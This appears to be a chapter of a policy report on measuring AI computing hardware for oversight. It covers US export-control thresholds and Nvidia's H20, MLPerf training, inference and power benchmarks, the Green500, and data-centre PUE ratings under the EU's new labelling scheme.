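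In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as controlled ones, and rewrote the thresholds. It told one commenter that it was keeping the interconnect bandwidth test, but the version of 3A090 it adopted does not include one. Total processing performance (TPP) alone was now enough to bring the A800 and H800 under control.

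The Bureau also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. (A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer.) The aim was to stop buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. The new thresholds were:

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a (stricter) | 4,800 or more | any |
| a (stricter) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
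| b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Suppose a maker splits an 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 16,000 into eight chips of 100 mm², each with a TPP of 2,000. Each small chip is below the 2,400 line, but its density is still 20 because area and performance shrank by the same factor, so the second row of the table covers it. If the maker splits the design into eleven chips instead, each has a TPP of about 1,455 and is not covered, but the buyer then has to connect eleven chips to replace one, which loses some performance.

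Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern processors, count towards the area, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding a big, cheap die from an older production line.

The rule exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, exceeds that limit with a TPP of about 5,285. The company designed another chip to fit the rule, a Chinese version called the 4090D. It has 11 per cent fewer cores, which lowers its TPP to about 4,700.

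The H20 was Nvidia's main response to the 2023 thresholds. Its dense 16-bit speed of 148 trillion operations per second gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 mm², so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. A die smaller than 740 mm² would have raised the density above 3.2, so the rule in effect made Nvidia use a full-size die for a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

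### Why memory bandwidth counts

The H20 has a low peak performance score, but Nvidia did not reduce its memory speed. It can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, 19 per cent more than the H100. This helps in decode, the stage when a model writes its answer, where memory speed limits performance.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, which fits in the memory of either chip. Reading the weights to generate one token takes at least 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 20.9 on the H100. The H20 can therefore generate up to 57 tokens per second for a single user, and the H100 up to 48.

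The order reverses in prefill, when the chips process the prompt. With this model, a 10,000-token prompt takes about 1.4 × 10^15 operations. At their peak 8-bit speeds, the H20 would need 4.7 seconds and the H100 0.7 seconds.

Batching also favours the H100, because the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit first. If each user's own text adds little memory traffic, the H20 keeps its lead up to about 44 answers at a time. A large service could well run more than that, although long conversations add memory traffic, which favours the H20.

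So the H20 was a poor chip for training but a good one for serving models to users, and TPP reflected only its weakness in training. The Bureau's stated concern in 2023 was the training of advanced models, and by that standard the H20 rule worked. If the aim was to limit China's total use of AI, TPP was the wrong measure for a growing share of the work because it leaves out memory bandwidth.

Officials had already begun to regulate memory, but separately from processors. The January 2026 paper *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* traces these changes.

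That paper describes a 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that accelerators use. It also describes memory bandwidth density, a memory stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The rule, part of 3A090, does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so it stopped a Chinese chip maker from buying the stacks but did not affect the H20.

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had required it to get an export licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The January 2026 rule then set a memory limit alongside the TPP limit in a published policy and defined both kinds of bandwidth.

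Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined speed, in GB/s, at which a chip exchanges data with its working memory, including both stacked memory inside the package and separate memory chips on the circuit board. The H200 has 4,800 GB/s and the MI325X has 6,000, both below the limit of 6,500. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not explain the figure, but it would exclude newer chips modified the way the H20 was, with reduced arithmetic performance and unchanged memory. Nvidia's B200 has about 8,000 GB/s, so a version modified this way would exceed the limit however low its TPP. The policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published it, which leaves little room for new chips designed to meet the limits.

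Interconnect bandwidth is the total speed, in both directions, of all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including its connection to the rest of the server but excluding traffic to other chips in the same package. It indicates how well the chip would work in a large cluster, which the 2022 link test was also meant to measure. The 2026 rule requires applicants to report interconnect bandwidth but sets no limit on it.

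Together, the two definitions ensure that no bandwidth goes uncounted. If a chip reaches some of its memory through a link to another device, that traffic may count as interconnect bandwidth, but whatever the maker leaves out of one total must go into the other. Definitional problems like this discouraged officials from using bandwidth measures in 2006, and dealing with this one took a page of notes.

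### A ceiling and its limits

For a chip on open sale, a peak score is easy to produce and hard to dispute, because the maker has already advertised the chip's speed and the rule uses the highest figure the maker claims. Nvidia, for example, could not easily report a lower speed to export officials after telling American buyers that a chip does 989.5 trillion operations per second.

This discipline is missing when a chip has no public datasheet. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, have to judge whether an order is for a controlled chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that designers may understate a chip's performance to the foundry. Contracts can bar the foundry from examining the design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. A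 customer can also have another company package the finished dies into a more powerful product.

The Bureau had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could reach the 3A090 thresholds, so its 2025 rule relies more on facts that companies in the supply chain can check. These include the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry can confirm with the packaging company. Both are cruder measures of performance than TPP but much harder to falsify.

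Even an accurately reported TPP does not measure utilisation, which depends heavily on the buyer's software. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of hardware-focused controls, argues that the US government must also track how efficiently Chinese developers use the chips they have. It suggests studying the papers, code and model weights that leading Chinese laboratories publish, which can reveal how they get more performance from uncontrolled chips.

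TPP also doesn't account for power. At their maximum rated power, the H200 does about 1.4 × 10^12 dense 16-bit operations per joule and the H20 about 0.4 × 10^12, but nobody could calculate these figures from TPP alone. An inspector with an electricity meter also needs to know the chip's power draw. Applicants under the January 2026 policy must state the chip's peak power draw at its highest TPP, which would be enough to calculate its peak efficiency.

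The best defence of TPP is that an export control needs an upper bound on a chip's performance. A score measured on real work depends on the software available at the time of the test, and software improves. A chip that scores just under the limit this year might score well over it next year, after it has been sold. TPP avoids this because software updates cannot make a chip do more dense operations than its arithmetic units allow. The seller also cannot lower a chip's TPP by choosing a benchmark on which it performs badly.

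A ceiling is useful to an inspector for the same reason. Dividing TPP by the bit length gives a chip's peak rate. A cluster of 1,000 H200s would therefore need at least 117 days of continuous running at 16 bits to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or at least 58 days at 8 bits, the fastest format on the datasheet. If the operator has had the chips for only a month, the inspector can rule out a run of that size on this cluster without knowing anything about its software. After six months, the inspector can conclude from the ceiling only that such a run was possible.

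The argument is weaker when the limit is meant to apply to usefulness in general, because a ceiling on arithmetic does little to limit work that depends on memory. It is weaker still when TPP has to serve as a common unit for counting hardware. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20 but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. If a treaty capped each country's total TPP, a country that filled its data centres with H20s could therefore have more than five times as much memory bandwidth as one that used H200s.

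## Benchmarks of accelerators and clusters at work

AMD's MI325X has about a third more total processing performance than Nvidia's H200. Yet in a 2025 round of MLPerf, computers built around the two chips were equally fast at fine-tuning a language model, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a narrower purpose. AMD's higher peak brought no visible advantage, probably because the time a real job takes also depends on memory, the links between chips and software. MLPerf tests all of these together, so its scores are more realistic than a peak figure but harder to interpret.

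### How MLPerf scores a system

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf benchmarks. Each MLPerf training test fixes a model, a dataset and a quality level, and the score is the time a system takes to train the model to that level. In a test that MLCommons introduced in November 2026, a language model trains on coding tasks until its accuracy reaches 69 per cent. Google reached that accuracy in 18 minutes with 640 of its Ironwood TPUs.

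Training is partly random, so two runs on the same machine can take noticeably different times. Under the rules in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, a submitter repeats each test a set number of times, drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. Even these averages vary by roughly 2.5 per cent for image tests and 5 per cent for the others, so a gap of 3 per cent between two language-model results means little. A run can also finish early because the model happened to need less data than usual. If a run takes fewer passes through the data than MLCommons' reference program does with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts its time to the expected number of passes.

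Entries fall into two divisions. In the closed division, all submitters train the same reference model with the same method, so the results compare machines and the software that runs on them. In the open division, submitters can change the model or the training method as long as they reach the target. Closed results also have a category for hardware availability. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, says the "Available" category covers only hardware that customers can buy or rent today.

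Even the closed division lets submitters choose the number format. MLCommons (2026) reports that entries in the June round used several methods of training with 4-bit numbers. The quality target limits the choice, because a model trained with too little precision would not reach it. But two closed results can come from arithmetic at different precisions, which matters when estimating the number of operations from a training time.

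MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system answers requests. In its offline scenario, the system has all the requests at the start and can batch them freely. In the server scenario, requests arrive at unpredictable times, and the system must meet limits on how long users wait for the first token and how quickly the remaining tokens follow. These limits reduce throughput considerably. In April 2026, Nvidia reported that a system of 288 GPUs running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced 2.49 million tokens per second offline and 1.56 million in the server scenario. A newer interactive scenario for the same model requires five times the server scenario's token rate for each user.

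MLCommons changes the tests often. Five of the eleven data-centre tests in the April 2026 inference round were new or updated (MLCommons, 2026). These changes keep the tests close to what companies run, but they make results hard to compare over long periods, so an agreement between states would probably have to use one fixed version of the tests.

### Training results from June and November 2026

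The June round, called Training v6.0, drew 95 systems from 24 organisations, with 13 kinds of accelerator. About 60 per cent of the systems had more than one server. Nvidia lists the fastest time on each test, all with its own chips. The last column of this table multiplies the number of chips by the time:

| Test | Accelerators | Minutes | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | 276 |
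| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 | 965 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 512 GB300 | 7.43 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1,024 GB200 | 4.46 | 76 |
| Llama 2 fine-tuning, 70 billion parameters | 512 GB300 | 0.40 | 3 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 512 GB300 | 17.1 | 146 |
| DLRM, recommendations | 64 GB300 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

The two-minute benchmark run covers only a small part of the work of training a leading language model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train the original V3 on older chips, roughly ten thousand times the figure in the table. Because the benchmark run is so short, it leaves out most of the hardware failures and restarts that slow a run lasting months, so a long run will usually be somewhat less efficient than the benchmark suggests.

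The November round, v6.1, brought the first MLPerf Training results for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the GB300. These are times on the DeepSeek-V3 test, from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* and CoreWeave's announcement:

| Accelerators | Submitter | Minutes | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 GB300 | Google | 31.96 | 136 |
| 1,024 GB300 | Nvidia | 8.03 | 137 |
| 10,240 GB300 | Nvidia | 1.38 | 236 |
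| 2,048 Ironwood | Google | 5.03 | 172 |
| 4,096 Ironwood | Google | 2.62 | 179 |
| 8,192 Ironwood | Google | 1.70 | 232 |
| 256 Rubin | CoreWeave | 17.65 | 75 |
| 1,024 Rubin | Nvidia | 4.14 | 71 |

The fastest system on this list also uses its chips least efficiently. Nvidia's cluster of 10,240 GB300s finished 5.8 times as fast as its cluster of 1,024, but used 72 per cent more accelerator-hours. As a cluster grows, each chip gets a smaller share of the work and spends more of its time exchanging results with the others. Google's Ironwood chips lost little efficiency when the cluster doubled from 2,048 to 4,096, but the 8,192-chip cluster had four times as many chips as the smallest and was only three times as fast.

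Submitters describe the efficiency lost at larger scales in favorable terms. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion*, a collection of submitters' own statements, CoreWeave calls its June scaling "near-linear". Its times for DeepSeek-V3 were 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s and 2.02 minutes on 8,192, so training was 2.7 times as fast with four times as many chips.

Results from the November round also show why it is hard to count different chips in one unit. In Nvidia's (2026) comparison of equal numbers of Rubin and GB300 chips, Rubin was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3, 1.6 times as fast on the two smaller language models, and 1.4 times as fast on recommendations and the new coding test. A country with many Rubins would want a treaty to count each one as 1.4 GB300s rather than 2.

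The results also cover only part of the hardware an inspector would care about. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, the largest AMD entry in November had 128 accelerators. The same article puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 site at 550,000 Nvidia chips, more than fifty times the size of the largest cluster in the round.

### How MLPerf Power measures energy

MLPerf is mainly a speed test, but submitters can add energy measurements. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan et al., 2024) describes the method, which differs greatly between a single server and a large cluster.

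For inference, the submitter connects a calibrated power analyser between the server and the wall socket. A second computer, called the director, synchronises its clock with the server's, starts the test and records the analyser's readings. The submitter uses a trial run to find the highest current and voltage, then sets the analyser to the right range for the official run. Each measurement lasts at least 60 seconds, and shorter jobs repeat to fill that time. Dividing the number of requests per second by the average watts gives requests per joule.

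This is impractical for a training cluster with thousands of servers, often in a secure building. Submitters instead read power from the monitoring hardware inside each server, or from the unit that distributes electricity to a rack, provided everything on that unit is working on the job. A program adds up each server's power samples over time, from the start of training to the end, and totals the results for all servers. Submitters must document how accurate their sensors are.

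The power used by network switches is particularly hard to measure, because many have poor power sensors and cloud companies do not like to reveal how they have connected their machines. The rules therefore let submitters estimate it if they explain their method. The measurement excludes separate storage servers, data-centre cooling and the preparation of data before training.

Leaving out cooling makes some comparisons unfair. The fans in an air-cooled server draw power inside the measurement boundary, while most of the equipment that cools a liquid-cooled server is elsewhere in the building. Two servers could therefore use the same total energy for a job and get different scores. Tschand and colleagues leave proper accounting for cooling to future work. They deliberately exclude the building's general overheads because these provide little information about the AI system and are hard to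 verify.

How much the boundary matters is easy to see with eight of the invented 1,000-watt accelerators from earlier, working at 40 per cent utilisation in one server. Together they do 3.2 × 10^15 useful FLOP/s. If the rest of the server draws 3,000 watts and its share of the network 600, the efficiency comes out as follows:

| Boundary | Power | Useful FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only | 8,000 W | 4.0 × 10^11 |
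| Whole server | 11,000 W | 2.9 × 10^11 |
| Server and network | 11,600 W | 2.8 × 10^11 |

To estimate a cluster's useful computation, an inspector should multiply its metered energy by an efficiency measured at the same boundary as the meter. Using the efficiency of the accelerators alone would overestimate the computation by 45 per cent.

Tschand and colleagues also warn against using a chip's rated power in place of a measurement, because the rating is a limit for designing the cooling and actual power use is often far lower. The difference matters when a vendor advertises work per watt. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) claims a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt over the previous generation on MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of AI services. A reader would need to know whether those watts are metered or rated, and what equipment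 they include, before comparing the gain with an MLPerf Power result.

### What the energy results show

Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 measurements from 60 systems. Most came from small devices and single servers: 792 from edge equipment outside data centres, 590 from data-centre inference, and 447 from tiny devices such as sensors. Only 12 came from training. The largest training system with a power measurement drew about 500 kilowatts. They estimate that the largest entries without a power measurement drew around 10 megawatts.

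The number of recent entries with power measurements is hard to establish. MLCommons (2025) called more power submissions the team's most critical short-term need. Its June 2026 training release counts systems, chips and submitters but not those entries, and neither does Kanter's (2026) April inference announcement, *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*. At least one entry in the November training round had power measurements, because the Korean standards body TTA listed its 44-kWh run there. But that run used one small server, which adds little to coverage of the large clusters that governments worry about.

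In the best-known finding, using 64 times as many accelerators on the Llama 2 fine-tuning test cut the training time by 93 per cent and used 3.8 times as much energy. The job ran about 14 times as fast, so it took about 4.5 times as many accelerator-hours. Energy rose less than accelerator-hours did, which implies that each accelerator drew roughly 15 per cent less power on average, presumably because it was idle more of the time.

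This result comes from three system sizes and one short job, and a large training run would lose much less efficiency when spread over many chips. Even so, an inspector who knew exactly which model an operator had fine-tuned, and on which chips, could still misjudge the energy used by nearly a factor of four without knowing the cluster's size.

A small change in the quality target can affect measured efficiency as much as a change of chip. MLPerf had two tests for BERT, an older language model, one requiring 99 per cent of the original model's accuracy and the other 99.9 per cent. At first, systems were about half as energy-efficient on the stricter test, because 8-bit whole numbers were not precise enough and submitters had to use 16-bit arithmetic. Newer chips could handle 8-bit numbers with fractional parts, and efficiency on the stricter test then rose to about 85 per cent of that on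 the looser one.

In the June 2026 training round, Krai, a British benchmarking company, ran the fine-tuning test on two Nvidia systems with chips of the same generation. Krai observed that the GH200 drew about 510 watts and the H200 about 700, though these were not official power results. The GH200 took 30 to 35 per cent longer, so its energy use per job, calculated as power multiplied by time, was 2 to 5 per cent lower. The simplified model of power limits given earlier predicts a saving of about 14 per cent for the same cut in power. The two chips have different memory, so this is an imperfect test of the model, but it suggests that real savings from a lower power limit can be modest.

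### The Green500 and 64-bit arithmetic

The Green500, a much older efficiency ranking, orders supercomputers by their speed per watt on Linpack, the test that the Top500 uses to rank them by speed alone. Linpack solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Solving *n* equations takes about ⅔ × n³ operations, so ten million equations take about 6.7 × 10^20 operations. A machine that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s would finish in about 11 minutes.

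Because the number of operations follows from *n*, Linpack gives a true rate in FLOP/s, and dividing that rate by power gives FLOP per joule. MLPerf provides neither figure directly. On units alone, the Green500 is better suited to compute accounting than MLPerf.

The rules for measuring power have three levels. At Level 1, the operator measures some of the servers and scales the result up to the whole machine. Level 2 requires a larger sample and includes the power used by other participating equipment, estimated if necessary. At Level 3, meters record the energy used by the entire machine throughout the run. Scores on the list may therefore differ considerably in quality, so the measurement level matters more than the second decimal place when comparing machines.

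KAIROS, a machine at the University of Toulouse, ranked first for energy efficiency in June 2026 with 73.3 billion operations per second per watt, according to Exame's *Mais de 80% dos supercomputadores mais rápidos do mundo usam tecnologia* (2026). It was still first in November. Among the largest machines, El Capitan in the United States achieves 60.94 billion and China's LineShine 52.07 billion, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

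Like adjusted peak performance, the older export score, the Green500 measures only 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to AI work. KAIROS does 7.3 × 10^10 operations per joule at 64 bits. Nvidia's H200, which is from the same generation as the chips in KAIROS, peaks at about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16 bits, nearly 20 times as many. Part of that gap comes from comparing a whole machine's measured performance with one chip's peak. But even at 40 per cent utilisation, the H200 would be more than seven times as efficient, so an inspector who used the Green500 figure to estimate AI training from energy use would get an estimate several times too low.

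Rankings can also change with precision. LineShine, which has no accelerators, leads the Top500 but drops to fourth on HPL-MxP, a variant of Linpack that does much of its work at lower precision. Its speed rises only 3.6 times on that test. Lux, an American machine with over 4,000 AMD accelerators, entered the Top500 at number 14 in November. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 0.317 × 10^18 operations per second at 64 bits, 20 × 10^18 at 8 bits and 40 × 10^18 at 4 bits. At 64 bits, Lux is about a seventh as fast as LineShine, but it might well be the better machine for training an AI model.

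Many of the most important AI sites are also missing from the top of the list. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the two largest that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, have computing power equal to about 2.1 million H100s. Neither is in the Top500's top ten. Taking part is voluntary, and a company that sells AI services gains little by interrupting its cluster's work to run the benchmark.

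### How far software moves a score

The largest recent gain without a change of GPU was in the DeepSeek-R1 server test. In the round before April 2026, Nvidia's GB300 system produced 2,907 tokens per second per GPU. Six months later, the cloud company Nebius reached 8,064 with the same kind of GPU. Nvidia advertises this as "up to 2.7x" and credits better software, including faster versions of the small programs that run on each GPU and a more even division of requests among GPUs.

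That is the most favourable of the four comparisons Nvidia published. On the offline version of the same test, throughput rose 1.68 times. With the older Llama 3.1 405B, it rose 1.52 times in the server scenario and 1.21 times offline. DeepSeek-R1 was new to MLPerf in the earlier round, so engineers probably had more left to improve. Nvidia calculated the per-GPU figures itself by dividing total throughput by the number of chips, and they are not official MLPerf scores. When Nvidia entered four linked racks in the same April round, the server result was only 5,400 tokens per second per GPU, so results from the same month and type of chip can differ by a third.

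Training gains are usually smaller but still large enough to change a ranking. Hardwareluxx reports that results on unchanged hardware improved in the November round by about 20 per cent for AMD and 20 to 85 per cent for Nvidia, depending on the model.

Software can also change the energy efficiency of the same hardware. Tschand and colleagues highlight software gains of "up to 28%" with almost no loss of speed, but that figure comes from one edge system running an old image-recognition test over four rounds. Efficiency changed more in their data for larger machines. Among data-centre entries with identical hardware in successive rounds, 89 per cent became more efficient and 18 per cent improved by more than half, so an inspector would be wrong to treat 28 per cent as the most that software could do.

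Tuning can even change how much computation the task needs. For the open division in June, HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of 72 GB300s, at first in 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which training makes only small changes to the model, cut the time to 158 minutes. Also using a smaller batch of examples for each update cut it to 50 minutes. Training became 9.5 times faster on the same hardware, probably because the model reached the quality target after seeing far less data, and so with far fewer operations.

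A benchmark result depends on the system, software and settings used in the test as well as on the chip. Along with the chip's name and score, a certificate would have to record the software version, numerical precision, batch size, number of chips and measurement boundary so that someone else could repeat the test.

For oversight, the result is best read as a lower bound on the hardware's performance. HPE's starting time shows how slowly a working rack can run before anyone tunes the job.

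The peak figure used in export law is a maximum, and measured performance can be far below it. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. A GB300 generating 8,064 tokens per second therefore performs about 6 × 10^14 operations per second, around 4 per cent of its 4-bit peak of 15 × 10^15. Before the software improved, it reached under 1.5 per cent. Text generation is an extreme case, and training gets much closer to the peak. But an official who had only the benchmark and the datasheet for this chip would know its capacity for arithmetic only to within a factor of about 25.

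## Efficiency ratings for whole data centres

Inspectors are most likely to get access to the meter at the edge of a site, which records all the electricity the site uses, including cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment. The usual measure of these overheads is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which the EU plans to grade on a public label for its larger data centres.

### PUE and what it leaves out

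PUE = total energy used by the site ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A site with no overheads would have a PUE of 1.0. Suppose a site's computers draw 10 megawatts (MW) on average, and its overheads take a fixed 1 MW plus a tenth of the computing power, for a total of 2 MW. Its PUE is 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2. Over a year the site would use about 105 gigawatt-hours, of which 88 would reach the computers.

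PUE treats all the energy that reaches a computer as useful. If every machine at this site sat idle and together they drew 3 MW, the overheads would fall to 1.3 MW and the PUE would rise to 1.43. The site would be doing no work, but its PUE would still be better than the European average of about 1.6 given in the European Commission's draft law, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026).

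Replacing obsolete chips can worsen a site's PUE. If the operator replaced its machines with ones that did the same work on half the power, the computers would draw 5 MW and the overheads 1.5 MW. The site would use 46 per cent less electricity, but its PUE would rise from 1.2 to 1.3.

The score also depends on where the operator measures the computing energy. A reading at the unit that distributes power to the racks includes losses in the cables between them, while a reading at the rack does not. The EU's revised draft of July 2026 moved the measurement to the rack. In *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the law firm Linklaters expects this change to lower PUE values, which would be an improvement, but it would raise them, because dividing the same total energy by a smaller computing figure gives a higher ratio. If 2 per cent of the power were lost in those cables,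 a site that had scored 1.24 would now score 1.27.

### The EU reporting duty and label

EU rules adopted in 2024 require operators to report data each year on any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power (the power demand of its computing equipment). Reports are due by 15 May and generally cover the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). A European database has collected them since September 2024.

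The Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft rating scheme in March 2026 and the final version in September. The database will generate a label for each site automatically, using data that operators already file. The label grades PUE and water usage effectiveness (WUE), which is the fresh water a site takes in, in litres, for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) set these thresholds in March, and later versions kept them:

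| Grade | PUE | WUE, litres per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | up to 1.25 | up to 0.2 |
| C | up to 1.35 | up to 0.4 |
| D | up to 1.5 | up to 0.6 |
| E | up to 1.7 | up to 0.8 |
| F | up to 1.9 | up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

The average European site would get an E for energy. The hypothetical site would get a B, and would drop to a C after replacing its old machines.

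The label also gives the site's name, operator, location and size category, and shows whether the site can supply waste heat and whether it offers services to the electricity grid, such as cutting its demand at peak times. It also shows how much of the energy is renewable. The final version added nuclear energy, which Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) calls the main change from the draft.

The label does not show how much electricity the site uses. According to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), everything an operator files about an individual site stays confidential unless it appears on the label. The public otherwise gets only national and EU totals. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and others lobbied the Commission for this secrecy.

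The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months from September to object to the regulation but could not amend it. They were still examining it on 10 November, when Nicolás González Casares, a Spanish member of the Parliament, called for consumption figures for every site, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*. If neither objects, the first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

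No site has to reach a particular grade. The Commission is considering minimum standards separately. Its consultation is open until 14 December 2026, and it plans to publish a proposal in the second quarter of 2027.

### Objections to the EU scheme

The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, expected operators to accept the simple label in the March draft. But its *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) objects that the scheme "does not address IT infrastructure efficiency". This omission is serious because the computers use five-sixths of the electricity at a site with a PUE of 1.2.

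The Commission's consultants had proposed a fuller label. Before the label's content was decided, the Uptime Institute (2026) noted that this version would need up to 20 indicators that the database did not yet collect, and that a simpler label would be easier to introduce. The Commission also has no agreed test to base an IT grade on. The server tests described earlier mostly exclude accelerators, and MLPerf results depend heavily on software and the choice of task. The regulation leaves indicators of IT energy performance to a review due by the end of 2028.

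The technology trade association CCIA Europe has a different objection, that a site in Finland and one in southern Spain face the same thresholds despite their different climates (Peters, 2026, *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). A document accompanying the label will explain how weather affects PUE, but the grade will not account for it. Adjusting for climate would make comparisons between operators fairer, though an inspector needs the unadjusted PUE to work out how much of a site's metered energy reached its computers.

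CCIA Europe also argues that AI hardware produces a lot of heat in a small space and needs advanced cooling, which the scheme penalises, but it does not ask for separate grades for AI sites. Its main example is evaporative cooling, which saves electricity by using water. Evaporating a litre of water removes roughly 0.7 kWh of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would use about 1.5 litres per kWh and get a G for water. To get an A, it could use evaporation for only about 7 per cent of its heat. CCIA Europe overstates the effect when it says the scheme is "restricting" such technologies, because the label sets no limits, but sites do face a trade-off between the two grades.

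A better reason to treat AI sites differently is that PUE has the same problem with cooling as MLPerf Power. It counts fans inside servers as computing equipment but pumps outside them as overhead. Suppose a site draws 12 MW, of which 10 MW goes to computing equipment, including 1 MW for server fans. If the operator replaces the fans with liquid cooling whose pumps draw 0.3 MW, the site's total power falls to 11.3 MW, but its PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.26. In practice, liquid cooling often also reduces the need for chillers, which could more than offset the rise in PUE.

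### Voluntary labels elsewhere

Most other data-centre labels cover very few sites. EDNA, part of the International Energy Agency's 4E programme on efficient equipment, reviewed thirteen schemes in Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania in *Data Centre Energy Efficiency Labels* (2025). All thirteen are voluntary, and one, Germany's PEER-DC, was still a proposal.

Eight of the schemes listed fewer than ten sites each, and two of those listed none. ENERGY STAR, which labels data-centre buildings as well as servers, listed the most, with 99. Together, the schemes had 288 listings, some of which may be for the same site. For comparison, the investigation that Schmidt and Joyner describe covered about 2,900 active and planned data centres in Europe alone.

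Voluntary labels predictably have low take-up, since an operator with a poor result can choose not to apply. For this reason, EDNA recommends mandatory labels for data centres above a minimum size, such as 500 kilowatts, to spare small operators. It also warns policymakers not to neglect the energy used by IT equipment, but acknowledges that there is no standard metric for IT efficiency. A mandatory label can therefore cover only the building's overheads for now.

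Schemes also differ in how they check that a site meets the criteria, which EDNA counts among the three main obstacles to a worldwide label. For example, the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry scheme, lists 15 certified sites, which an inspector could trust much more than the 51 it lists that certified themselves.

Labels also stay valid for different periods. ENERGY STAR and the Australian scheme NABERS require renewal every year, while a listing under the pact lasts four years, long enough for an operator to replace every accelerator at a site. EDNA recommends dating each label and reviewing performance annually. EDNA would let countries keep their own checking procedures while sharing the same criteria and thresholds, so two sites with the same grade might have gone through very different checks.

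### China's efficiency rules and the H20

Labels at most influence what operators buy, but a government can also set an efficiency requirement for chips. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning body, was advising companies to equip new and expanded data centres with chips that met new energy standards. According to *Nvidia China sales threatened by new environmental rules* (2025), a summary of that report, official documents showed that Nvidia's H20 did not meet the standards.

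Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing’s New Green Rules* (2025) adds that regulators had privately urged Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent not to buy the chip, and that strict enforcement would bar Chinese firms from buying it. Quartz reported that Nvidia had adjusted the chip to meet the rules and that its executives were seeking a meeting with the commission's chairman. All these accounts rely on a single Financial Times report, though it is fairly credible because it cited official documents.

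The accounts do not make clear which metric the commission used, and the H20's result would depend heavily on that choice. The H20 does only about a quarter as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H200, so it would do badly on that metric.

The order reverses for memory traffic per joule. The H20 can read about 10 gigabytes per joule at its rated 400 watts, while the H200 can read about 6.9 at 700 watts, so a standard based on generating text for a few users at a time might well have favoured the H20. Officials can therefore exclude a particular chip through their choice of test, without naming the chip.

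The efficiency rule probably decided few purchases. Within weeks, the US government required a licence to export the H20. In September 2025 Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips outright, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Because Chinese chips use more energy for the same work, local governments then cut electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that used them. That subsidy rewards operators for choosing less efficient chips, which suggests that Chinese officials cared more about domestic supply than about saving electricity.

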